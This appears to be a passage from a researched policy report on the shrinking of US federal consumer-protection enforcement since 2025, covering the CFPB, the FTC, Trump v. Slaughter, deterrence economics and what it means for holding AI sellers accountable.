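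The bureau also lost funding, which it draws from the Federal Reserve up to a legal cap. In July 2025, Congress lowered the cap from 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5 percent, a 46 percent reduction. Unlike the layoffs, that cut does not depend on any lawsuit. The bureau's acting director, White House budget director Russell Vought, also stopped requesting funds, arguing that the bureau could not legally take them while the Fed was losing money. A federal court rejected the argument in December 2025, according to Consumer Reports' *CFPB on “life support” one year after it was targeted for shutdown*.

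According to Senate Banking Committee Democrats, the bureau dropped at least 22 lawsuits between February 21 and May 28, 2025. Sixteen of them were filed before the last seven weeks of the Biden administration. The other six were filed during those weeks, and a new director might reasonably have wanted to review them. Under Vought, the bureau appears to have filed only one new case in 2025, against Synapse, a bankrupt financial-technology company. Late that year, it handed its remaining lawsuits to the Justice Department.

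None of the 22 cases appears to have centered on refusal notices or AI models. A more relevant case is a settlement with Citibank that the bureau ended early, in October 2025. In 2023, the CFPB had ordered the bank to pay $25.9 million for discriminating against Armenian Americans who applied for credit cards, and had found that employees gave rejected applicants false reasons. No algorithm was to blame, but applicants could hardly have discovered the violation from their letters.

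The bureau can also find such problems through complaints. Consumer Reports cites a Consumer Federation of America analysis that found more than 830,000 unresolved complaints. Both groups oppose the cuts, and the figure does not show how long the complaints have been delayed. The CFPB's leaders have told a court that they resumed processing complaints.

### The $19 billion estimate

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, put the cost to consumers of the CFPB's shrinking at "up to" $19 billion in 2025. An AP story gave the figure as "at least" $19 billion. *The Price of Gutting the CFPB* explains her staff's method.

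| Part of the estimate | Amount | How the staff reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Two abandoned rules | $15 billion | Expected yearly savings on credit-card late fees ($10 billion) and overdraft fees ($5 billion) |
| 22 dropped lawsuits | $3.5 billion | All the harm alleged in the eight cases with a dollar figure; nothing for the other 14 |
| Five settlements dropped, reduced or not paid out | $225 million | The most that consumers could still have received |
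| Complaints | $40 million | Refunds companies would have paid at the previous year's rate |

The total is too high for a single year. A Texas court had blocked the late-fee rule in May 2024, so consumers were not getting those savings under President Biden either. The overdraft rule was not due to start until October 2025 and would have saved consumers about $1.25 billion in its first three months. With both changes, the estimate for 2025 falls to about $5 billion, and that still assumes the CFPB would have won every dollar it alleged in court. The case against Capital One, which the bureau had accused of cheating savers out of interest, accounts for $2 billion of the estimate.

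Other errors lower the estimate. The staff counted 14 lawsuits as worth nothing and did not try to estimate what companies might do once they stopped expecting an investigation. The $19 billion also excludes the cost of unexplained or biased credit decisions, for which nobody seems to have a figure.

The bureau did not answer AP's request for comment. The administration and Republicans in Congress say the agency had grown too large and exceeded its powers, and the bureau's May 2025 notice stressed the burden on companies that face several regulators at once. These arguments are about whether the enforcement was worthwhile and do not contradict the fact that it declined.

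### The lawsuit over the layoffs

The bureau still has staff mainly because their union, the National Treasury Employees Union, sued in February 2025. Judge Amy Berman Jackson barred mass firings that March. On April 11 an appeals court narrowed her order and allowed cuts after a "particularized assessment" of how many people the bureau needed, as the law firm Orrick explained in *D.C. Circuit Narrows District Court’s Preliminary Injunction in CFPB Fight* (2025). Six days later, Vought sent layoff notices to nearly 1,500 employees. Jackson blocked the layoffs the next day, according to Banking Dive.

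A panel of the appeals court threw out Jackson's order in August 2025 but delayed the effect of its ruling, and the full court then agreed to rehear the case. On June 19, 2026, the full court sent the case back to Jackson to consider the revised plan and refused to let the layoffs begin in the meantime.

Bloomberg Government's *Vought’s Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* reports that Jackson had accused government lawyers of making false statements about their plans. The administration says that she exceeded her authority, that it never made a final decision to close the bureau, and that fired employees should have taken their complaints to the board that hears federal personnel disputes.

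Relocating employees could also reduce the bureau's staff to the number sought in the layoff plan, though more slowly. In May 2026, the bureau said it would move all its staff to Washington, where its new office has room for about 550 people. Employees in other cities may quit rather than move, and the dispute over the layoff plan does not cover the relocation.

That litigation is now on hold. In June, President Trump nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term, to lead the bureau. The two sides asked Jackson to wait so that Johnson, if confirmed, could decide whether he wants the layoffs. She agreed on July 10, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU Jointly Seek and Obtain Stay of Litigation* (2026), and her ban on mass firings remains in force. The parties must report back within two days of his confirmation,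 or after January 3, 2027, if the Senate has not confirmed a director by then.

The Senate Banking Committee approved Johnson 13–11 on September 17 (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). Democrats objected that he was too close to the industry. The full Senate does not appear to have confirmed him as of early December.

### What the states have done

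In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used AI models to underwrite loans. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair results, and that one of them used the average default rate at applicants' colleges, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. She also alleged that the company automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Because the case settled, no court ruled on these claims.

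Earnest had to set up written policies for its models, test the models for unlawful disparities and report to the attorney general. These requirements reach further into a company's operations than the FTC's order against DoNotPay, which restricted only its advertising. The allegation about colleges depended on the effect of an input rather than on anyone's intent, and the CFPB gave up cases of that kind in its 2026 rule. Massachusetts can still bring them under its own law.

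States have also picked up some of the cases the bureau dropped. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Capital One over its savings accounts in May 2025 and the company behind the payment service Zelle that August. *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (Wolak, 2026) reported that states more generally were expanding their enforcement. The New York suits weaken the assumption in Warren's estimate that consumers lost everything when the CFPB dropped its cases.

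Oversight of AI underwriting is harder for the states to take over. One attorney general settled with one lender, and the settlement does not bind other lenders. A state can sue a national bank for breaking certain laws, but federal law generally bars it from sending in examiners, so it has to suspect a problem with a bank's model before it can find out how the model works. A denial letter that gives a plausible but false reason is unlikely to raise that suspicion.

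## How far federal enforcement has fallen since 2025

How far federal enforcement has fallen depends on the agency and on whether one counts cases dropped, cases brought or staff. The CFPB's losses of staff, funding and lawsuits were unusually heavy. The FTC brought 49 new consumer-protection complaints in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, only six fewer than the year before.

### Public Citizen's count of dropped cases

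President Trump inherited federal investigations, lawsuits and settlements involving companies when he took office in January 2025. Public Citizen, a progressive advocacy group founded by Ralph Nader, keeps a list of them and notes which ones his administration ended or froze. The list draws on court and government records, companies' reports to investors and news coverage.

By early March 2025, Public Citizen had found 89 companies that benefited from cancelled or frozen enforcement, according to Axios' *Dozens of companies get a pass from Trump administration, study finds* (2025). The number was 165 after six months and 166 after a year. Public Citizen's one-year report, *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, counts 159 actions against those 166 companies, of which the administration had cancelled 145 and frozen 14. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026)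 also reported 14 halted actions but put the cancelled ones at 162, which does not match Public Citizen's own page.

The total barely grew in the second half of the year. The administration may have dropped most of what it wanted to drop by the summer of 2025, or the group may have removed some entries as it added others.

| Agency | Actions cancelled or frozen in the first year | Share of 159 |
|---|---|---|
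| Justice Department | 53 | 33% |
| CFPB | 45 | 28% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets | 30 | 19% |
| FTC | 11 | 7% |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job-discrimination law | 10 | 6% |

Consumer protection was the largest subject, with 64 actions, and the CFPB probably accounts for most of them. The FTC accounts for only 11 actions in the report, and these appear to lean toward competition law. The four that the report describes in detail all concerned competition, including a price-discrimination suit against PepsiCo and the challenge to Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision.

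### Technology, cryptocurrency and AI

Public Citizen's six-month report on the technology industry, *Deleting Tech Enforcement*, found that at least 104 companies faced at least 142 federal actions when Trump took office. By the time of the report, the administration had withdrawn 38 of those actions and halted nine, together a third of the total.

| Type of company | Dropped or halted | Example |
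|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 23 | SEC suit against Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange |
| Financial technology | 11 | CFPB suit against Solo Funds over the hidden cost of its loans |
| AI | 3 | Labor Department inquiry into wages at Scale AI |
| Other technology | 11 | Justice Department suit against SpaceX over hiring |

The rows add up to 48 because an inquiry into PayPal's digital currency appears to belong to both of the first two groups.

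Cryptocurrency cases raise the one-third figure considerably. The administration had dropped or frozen cases against 23 of the 27 cryptocurrency companies on the list. Outside that industry, it had dropped or halted a little over a fifth of the actions. Trump had campaigned as an ally of the industry, and in April 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop pursuing trading platforms for what criminals did on them. A fully staffed agency could have made the same policy change.

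All three AI entries come from one matter. The Labor Department was investigating whether Scale AI had underpaid and misclassified the contractors it hires to help train AI systems. In May 2025 it closed that inquiry and parallel ones into two partners, HireArt and Upwork. None of the three inquiries concerned how an AI product behaved or what its seller had claimed.

Nine other AI companies were on the list of inherited cases. They included Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, all of which eventually settled with the FTC. By this measure, the administration had dropped no consumer-protection cases about AI products in its first six months. The FTC set aside the Rytr order later, that December.

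The list would not show whether officials had stopped working on an investigation without closing it. Under President Biden, the FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI's handling of data and ChatGPT's false statements about people. Public Citizen still listed it as open, and the FTC has never announced a result. In January 2025, over Andrew Ferguson's objection, the FTC referred a complaint to the Justice Department about the risks of Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, to young users. No suit appears to have followed.

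### The limits of the count

Public Citizen acknowledges that its list is incomplete, because agencies do not disclose every investigation. It also notes that an investigation does not prove a violation, and that a different administration might not have brought a case either. Some of the cases were weak. The FTC, for example, dropped its challenge to the Activision deal after failing to get a court order temporarily blocking it.

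The group also defines "canceled" broadly. It counts settlements it considers too soft, such as a health-care merger that the Justice Department allowed in return for the sale of some businesses and a civil penalty. It lists two foreign-bribery investigations of Pfizer as canceled because the company stopped mentioning them in its reports to investors, which is reasonable but indirect evidence.

The technology figures also count some matters more than once. Microsoft and Activision each have an entry for the same merger, as do Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper Networks. Counting each merger and the Scale AI inquiry only once would reduce the technology count from 47 to 43. The total of 142 presumably contains similar duplicates, so the share might not change much.

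The group estimates that 18 companies avoided $3.1 billion in penalties, but two cases account for 79 percent of the total. In the larger one, the SEC had wanted $1.95 billion from the cryptocurrency company Ripple. A judge set the penalty at $125 million in 2024, and Trump's SEC dropped its appeal, so the estimate assumes the agency would have won the appeal and received the full amount. In the other, prosecutors had sought $660 million in restitution from Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck company Nikola, whom Trump pardoned.

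Public Citizen found that 55 of the 166 companies had ties to the administration, including donations to Trump's inauguration. The group does not compare them with companies whose cases continued, so the figure alone is not good evidence of favoritism. Amazon gave $1 million to the inauguration and still had to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case that September.

The biggest gap in the group's count is that it covers only inherited cases. An agency that dropped 20 inherited cases and opened 30 new ones would have the same score as an agency that dropped 20 and opened none. The count also has no baseline, since every new administration drops some of its predecessor's cases and nobody appears to have counted them the same way for 2017 or 2021. It is good evidence that the administration ended many cases quickly, but it cannot establish how much enforcement remains.

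### The FTC's staff and money

The FTC's records cover both old and new cases. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so the 2025 figures include almost four months under President Biden.

| Fiscal year | Funding | Full-time staff | Money returned to consumers or the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $351 million | 1,123 | $562.1 million |
| 2022 | $376.5 million | 1,119 | $639.8 million |
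| 2023 | $430 million | 1,217 | $623.6 million |
| 2024 | $425.7 million | 1,292 | $340.8 million |
| 2025 | $425.7 million | 1,225 | $353.9 million |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | 1,100 (planned) | Not yet reported |

The FTC used 5 percent fewer staff in 2025 than in 2024, but still more than in any year from 2019 to 2023. National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026) reports a planned staff level for 2026 that is 15 percent below 2024 and almost exactly the 2019 level. By comparison, the press reported in 2025 that NHTSA would lose 28 percent of its staff.

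The FTC itself requested the cut. Ferguson asked for $383.6 million and 1,100 staff in the agency's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, sent to Congress in May 2025, and Congress provided that amount. According to the FTC, he told a House subcommittee that the agency was meeting Trump's goal of a smaller government. A year earlier, Lina Khan had asked for 1,443 staff, including nine more technologists, partly because of AI.

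Ferguson changed course in April 2026, when he asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 staff for 2027. He told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that he needed the money to pay for expensive lawsuits and hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. This is some evidence that the smaller budget was hampering the agency's work, although he described a need mostly in competition cases.

The money returned fell by 45 percent between 2023 and 2024, when Khan was still chair, and has been fairly level since. The table uses figures from the FTC's *Annual Performance Report for Fiscal Year 2025 and Annual Performance Plan*, which shows the total rising by 4 percent in 2025. The agency's earlier budget request put the 2024 total at $368 million, and if that figure is used, the total fell by 4 percent in 2025.

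The amount of money the FTC returns to consumers is a poor measure of current enforcement, because it can take years to reach them. Much of what the FTC paid out in 2025 came from cases it had won earlier. Amazon's $1.5 billion in refunds will raise the totals for several years, even if the agency brings few new cases.

### The FTC's cases

New complaints are a better measure of current work.

| Consumer-protection result | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
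|---|---|---|---|
| New complaints in federal court | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| New complaints in the agency's own process | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| All new complaints | 54 | 55 | 49 |
| Court injunctions and orders to pay consumers | 39 | 71 | 49 |
| Court judgments with civil penalties | 22 | 22 | 14 |
| Refunds and surrendered profits ordered by courts | $193.8 million | $559.2 million | More than $1.8 billion |
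| Civil penalties ordered by courts | $327.8 million | $69.6 million | More than $1 billion |

New complaints fell by a modest 11 percent in 2025, according to the budget document for 2026 and the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2025 Congressional Budget Justification* and *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. But the annual total does not separate complaints filed under Khan from those filed under Ferguson. If Khan's commission hurried to file cases before it left, Ferguson's commission filed fewer than the total suggests. The 2026 figures will be the first for a full year under Trump, and the agency usually publishes such figures in the spring.

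The much larger sums in 2025 came mostly from Amazon, which the FTC had accused of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent. The company agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Without that settlement, court-ordered refunds would have been about $300 million, between the totals for the two previous years. The FTC sued Amazon under Biden, but Ferguson's commission could have dropped the case or settled for much less.

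The FTC also began substantial cases of its own in 2025. It sued Uber over subscriptions, Ticketmaster over its prices, and the operators of LA Fitness over memberships that were hard to cancel. It also took action against Apitor, a maker of robot toys whose app allegedly let a company in China collect children's locations without their parents' consent. The $500,000 penalty was suspended because Apitor could not pay.

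The FTC also issued fewer consumer-protection reports in 2025 (nine, down from 14) and fewer new or revised educational publications (56, down from 206). Meanwhile, consumer reports in its fraud database rose from 9.0 million to 9.3 million. The agency also had to start enforcing the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. It estimated that enforcement would need 19 staff in the first year, and in the same document requested a smaller workforce overall.

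A count of cases leaves out whom the agency chooses to pursue. Its 2027 budget request lists "censorship" by large technology companies and deceptive claims about gender treatment for children among the president's priorities, and a suit about either would count the same as one about a dangerous chatbot.

### The Justice Department's Consumer Protection Branch

Federal enforcement also lost the Justice Department's Consumer Protection Branch, which is not counted in the FTC's staff numbers. The FTC generally has to offer a case for civil penalties to the department before it can sue on its own, and the branch handled those referrals. It also handled cases for the CPSC and criminal cases over unsafe food, drugs and household products.

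The Justice Department closed its Consumer Protection Branch at the end of September 2025. It moved the criminal work to the Fraud Section of its Criminal Division and the civil work to a new enforcement branch in its Civil Division. The laws did not change, and the FTC can still sue by itself if the department declines a case. But the department no longer has a team that works only on consumer cases, which must now compete for its lawyers' attention with other kinds of fraud and the administration's other lawsuits.

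The branch had done a lot of the FTC's work against illegal telemarketing, including suits against companies that carried millions of automated calls. It would also normally have handled the Snap complaint. Its closure may have made that case less likely, but the department had already held the complaint for eight months by then.

Civil-penalty judgments fell from 22 to 14, but the branch did not close until the last day of that fiscal year. Uncertainty about its future may have slowed some cases earlier in 2025. As with new complaints, the 2026 figures will be a much better test of the closure's effect.

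### The removal of two commissioners

On March 18, 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and Trump accused neither of them of these. His lawyers argued that the restriction was unconstitutional.

The main obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a Supreme Court decision about the same agency. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, over policy differences. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court unanimously upheld the limit on removal. In 1926 it had ruled that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, but it held that a postmaster exercised executive power, while the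 FTC's work was mainly like that of a legislature or a court.

Slaughter won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by the 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement in September 2025 and took the case itself. On June 29, 2026, it ruled against her 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

### The majority and the dissent

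The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the reasoning in Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion. Roberts started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive power" to one president. He concluded that officials who exercise some of that power do so on the president's behalf and must answer to the president, which they do not really do if the president cannot fire them.

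The Constitution does not mention removal, so Roberts relied on history. The delegates who wrote it chose a single president because they wanted an energetic executive. When the first Congress set up the first departments in 1789, it specified who would keep a department's papers if the president removed its head. Roberts inferred that Congress believed the president already had the power to remove such officials.

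Roberts then applied the principle to the FTC, which issues binding rules, decides cases in its own proceedings and sues companies in federal court. In his view, an agency that "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties exercises executive power. The Court had been narrowing *Humphrey's Executor* since the 1980s, and he argued that keeping it would mean departing from almost every later decision on the subject.

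Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She noted that the delegates had not debated removal, and argued that the majority had passed over early writers and judges who disagreed with it. She thought the history was too unsettled for the Court to find a clear rule in it.

The majority's view of the FTC's work is well supported. An agency that collects a $1 billion penalty from Amazon is executing the law in any ordinary sense, and the 1935 description of it was hard to defend. The further conclusion that Congress may never require a good reason for firing the people who run such an agency also depends on the disputed history.

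The dissenters' best point is that the majority's test would seem to cover the Federal Reserve, which also issues binding rules and penalizes banks. Yet on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the Fed's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition." Sotomayor asked why only the agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt.

The ruling directly covers only FTC commissioners, but its reasoning probably extends to the CPSC, whose three Democratic commissioners Trump had also fired. That reasoning may eventually extend to the administrative law judges who hear contested FTC complaints, because the Court did not decide whether a president can remove lower-ranking officials directly. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, acknowledged that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had expected presidents to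 control them. He noted that Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take the powers back.

Trump already had practical control of the FTC before the ruling. In the spring of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was lobbying the White House to prevent the FTC's antitrust trial against Meta. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, and the Justice Department's antitrust chief met Trump in the Oval Office and persuaded him to let the case go ahead, according to Public Citizen. The trial took place, but Ferguson evidently thought he needed the president's approval to continue the case.

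The FTC's budget requests changed in the same direction. Khan's request for 2025 described the FTC as "an independent agency," while Ferguson's request for 2027 sought money "to effectively pursue President Trump's agenda."

Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only commissioners in April 2026, and they cast the only two votes on the AI policy proposal in July. Bedoya had resigned in June 2025 while challenging his removal, and Melissa Holyoak left that autumn to become a federal prosecutor in Utah. The other three of the five seats still appear to be vacant. The FTC Act allows no more than three commissioners from one party but does not require a president to appoint anyone from another party.

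## Whether fewer enforcers make AI companies less accountable

The FTC planned for 15 percent fewer staff in 2026 than it had in 2024, and the CFPB has lost far more. Those losses hurt the public only if they lead companies to behave worse or leave injured people with nobody else to turn to.

### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, that people break the law when they expect to gain more that way than by spending their time and money on something else. On this view, lawbreakers do not need unusual motives. In the simplest version, a company compares the profit from an offense with the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught times the size of the penalty.

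Suppose the seller of the hypothetical drug chatbot earns an extra $10 million from its false headline and would pay a $20 million penalty if an agency won a case against it. If the chance of that is 60 percent, the expected penalty is $12 million, and the company does better with an honest headline. If the chance falls to 30 percent, the expected penalty is $6 million, and the false headline is more profitable. The penalty would then have to exceed about $33 million to deter the company.

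Congress could in theory make up for halving enforcement by doubling penalties, but many sellers could not pay them. A threat of $33 million means little to a company with $5 million in the bank, and the FTC collected $50,000 of its $18 million judgment against Air AI.

The FTC also usually cannot seek a penalty for a first offense. If the worst outcome for the chatbot company were refunding the $10 million, a 60 percent chance of enforcement would cost it $6 million on average. The company would still gain on average unless it was certain to be caught, so refunds alone do not deter violations, however many investigators the agency has. Legal fees, bad publicity and a twenty-year order are further deterrents, but a seller that plans to close within a year may not care about the last two.

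Most companies face several enforcers. Suppose the FTC has a 40 percent chance of catching the chatbot company and a state attorney general has a 30 percent chance, that these chances are independent, and that only one of them can collect the $20 million. The chance that at least one catches the company is 58 percent, and the expected penalty is $11.6 million. If the FTC's chance drops to 20 percent, the combined chance falls to 44 percent and the expected penalty to $8.8 million, so the company lies. If the state then raised its own chance to 37.5 percent, the expected penalty would rise to $10 million, and the company would break even by lying.

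A fairly small drop in federal enforcement can therefore change a company's decision, and a fairly small increase in state enforcement can reverse that change. But states often build on federal investigations, and when they do, a weaker FTC also makes state enforcement less likely.

Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity. If that holds for companies, bigger penalties are a poor substitute for enforcers.

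### Evidence from workplace safety

The best evidence on whether enforcement changes what companies do comes from workplace safety inspections. California's safety regulator chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar employers that the regulator had not inspected. Injuries fell 9.4 percent and their cost fell 26 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put firms out of business.

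The estimate's plausible range is wide, from about 2 to 18 percent fewer injuries. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates its causal evidence as moderate. The regulator picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it picked from, so they built their own comparison group. An inspector may also point out hazards a manager had missed, so some of the improvement may come from advice.

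A single case can also affect companies that the agency never visits. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues a press release when a workplace's penalties pass a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used that cutoff to estimate the effect of the publicity. Other companies within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations afterward, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

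In Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, Johnson explained his calculation that one OSHA press release had the same effect as 210 inspections. Over three years, OSHA typically makes about 311 inspections of facilities in the same industry within 31 miles of the offender, and violations there fell by 30 percent after the press release. An earlier study estimated that an ordinary inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. Multiplying 311 by 30 percent and dividing by 48 percent gives about 194, so Johnson presumably used unrounded figures. His result depends heavily on the 48 percent estimate.

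This evidence suggests that an agency's case count can understate its influence. But the press releases worked only where unions were strong, apparently because workers there could use the bad publicity to demand changes. For the FTC's announcements about AI sellers to have a similar effect, someone would need similar leverage, such as business customers who can cancel a contract. People who buy a $15 chatbot and cannot tell that its answers are wrong have much less leverage.

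### Evidence on technology and algorithms

No study appears to have measured how enforcement, or the loss of it, changes what AI developers do. The closest evidence comes from an FTC case against YouTube and from the use of algorithms in lending and hiring.

After the FTC accused YouTube of breaking the children's privacy law, the company agreed to limit personalized advertising and some other features on children's videos from January 2020. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared children's channels with others among 5,066 leading American channels. The children's channels produced 13 percent less content and lost 20 percent of their views, and viewers rated their videos lower. The settlement therefore changed the behavior of creators whom the FTC had not sued, but it also left children with less to watch.

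Lending is a closer comparison to AI, since lenders have used algorithms for decades and fair-lending law has long applied to them. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review."

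Interviewees said that regulators' examinations drove the work more than private lawsuits did. Some also used news of another lender's settlement to press their own managers for better practices, much as workers used OSHA's press releases. Losing CFPB examinations could therefore matter even if borrowers kept every right to sue.

Regulation did much less to ensure that the work was good. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the least discriminatory one that performed almost as well as the original. A lawyer at another lender said the bank often skipped statistical testing, partly because regulators' expectations were unclear. Executives could also reject the fair-lending team's advice if they thought a fairer model cost too much.

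The interviewees were not a representative sample, and compliance staff have a reason to say enforcement matters, because it justifies their jobs. But other researchers have heard similar accounts. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, reports that practitioners often cite regulatory risk to persuade their companies to invest in responsible AI work.

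New York City's law on AI hiring tools has almost no enforcement behind it. Since July 2023, employers that use certain tools have had to publish a yearly bias audit. The law lets the city act on complaints but not investigate on its own initiative, and job applicants cannot sue under it. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers knew of no complaints to the city.

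The maximum fine is $547,500 a year, but an employer that expects no complaint has little reason to fear it. Publishing an audit could also give evidence to people suing over discrimination. The students' results do not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

### The case for a leaner FTC

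DiResta calls the FTC's current approach to AI "narrower – but not passive." Ferguson, its chair, opposes new AI laws for now. According to Zweifel-Keegan, even if existing law proved inadequate, Ferguson would not want to rely only on established companies' views on how to regulate them. This is sensible, because rules that a rich developer can easily afford to follow may keep out a poorer one.

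The best evidence for a smaller agency is that regulators often choose their targets badly. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each federal workplace inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. The paper estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where the agency expected to do the most good. To prevent as much harm after its planned staff cut, the FTC would need each remaining employee to prevent about 17 percent more, which looks modest by comparison.

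But OSHA can use injury records to predict where workers will get hurt. The FTC relies heavily on complaints, and a person whose chatbot missed a dangerous drug combination may never know to complain. To choose its AI cases well, the agency needs people who can test products and interpret companies' records. A smaller agency can still hire them, but it has to give up other work.

Exaggeration about AI may also be too common for a few cases to control. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026) describes a working paper by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, who studied more than 7,800 corporate filings. About two-thirds of companies' AI disclosures stressed benefits and left out significant risks, such as system failures. These disclosures are made to investors and are not advertisements, and leaving out a risk is not necessarily illegal. But the finding suggests that one-sided descriptions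 of AI extend well beyond the small sellers the FTC has sued.

A smaller FTC is most likely to succeed against claims that an outsider can easily check, like Workado's claim about its AI detector, and least likely to succeed where the evidence is inside the company.

### Private lawsuits are getting harder too

*The Vanishing Enforcer* (Juzgenbayev, 2026) raises the concern that federal agencies are retreating just after the Supreme Court made it harder for consumers to sue. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a person who sues there must have suffered a concrete injury. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Court held that a company's "bare procedural violation" of a consumer law does not meet this requirement.

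The Court went further in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court let 1,853 of them sue over the false alerts because TransUnion had sent their reports to outside businesses. The other 6,332 could not sue because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files.

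The Court reasoned partly that the president, not uninjured private plaintiffs, is responsible for enforcing the law on the public's behalf. Juzgenbayev argues that this reasoning depends on the government actually enforcing the law. His main example is debt collection, where courts restricted private suits and left systemic violations to the CFPB, which then cut back its enforcement.

The same gap could appear in AI lending. Suppose a bank denies someone a loan and sends her a letter with a false reason generated by its model. She probably has a concrete injury if she wasted months trying to fix the wrong problem. But if she threw the letter away, a federal court might treat the false reason as a bare procedural violation, even if the bank sent it to thousands of people.

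Public Citizen's *Paper on how consumer protection enforcement is going away* discusses arbitration clauses, a limit that Juzgenbayev leaves out. Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time, which rules out class actions. Almost nobody would start an arbitration to recover the $15 price of the drug chatbot. These clauses do not bind the FTC or a state attorney general, so public enforcement may be the only practical remedy.

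The best reply is that state courts do not have to follow Article III, so many can hear claims that federal courts must turn away, including some under federal consumer laws. Arbitration clauses still apply in state court, however, and some state laws, including California's Unfair Competition Law, have their own injury requirements.

Juzgenbayev's argument also applies much less to serious physical harm, because a family whose child has died can easily show a concrete injury. The two retreats together do the most damage where an AI product causes small losses to many people or harms them without their knowledge.

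### Whether the states can fill the gap

The states have already sued OpenAI and won a very large settlement from Meta. Whether they could replace a shrinking federal government depends on their money and expertise. These are hard to measure because there appear to be no national totals, comparable to the FTC's budget and staff figures, for what attorneys general spend on consumer protection or how many technical experts they employ.

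State enforcers may lack the expertise to hold AI companies accountable. California requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, and its attorney general can enforce that law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that enforcing it would take a lot of resources when there is "little expertise within state government around AI issues." Enforcement could also draw staff away from worse offenses. If California has trouble enforcing its law, smaller states would probably have trouble enforcing similar ones.

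In 2025, a coalition led by New Jersey and New York told courts that dismantling the CFPB would cause states and their residents irreparable harm, according to Law360's *Inside State AGs Arguments Defending The CFPB*. This is some evidence that the states did not think they could replace the bureau. But courts normally require a showing of irreparable harm before granting a preliminary injunction, so the coalition had a strong reason to stress its dependence on the bureau.

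Former CFPB officials are moving to state attorney general offices, nonprofits and public-interest law firms, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Rohit Chopra, the CFPB's director under President Biden, has a new role with the Democratic attorneys general's association. Hudson Cook's *bipartisan enforcement is rising in consumer finance* predicts that this will lead to joint state investigations of algorithmic bias, among other subjects. Within days of the announcement of Chopra's role, seven attorneys general wrote to the six largest "buy now, pay later" lenders to request information about their products.

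Cornerstone Research's *Consumer Financial Enforcement After Six Months of the Trump Era CFPB* (2025) found that state or private lawsuits were also continuing some of the enforcement the bureau had abandoned. But former federal officials no longer have their old powers, such as the power to examine national banks.

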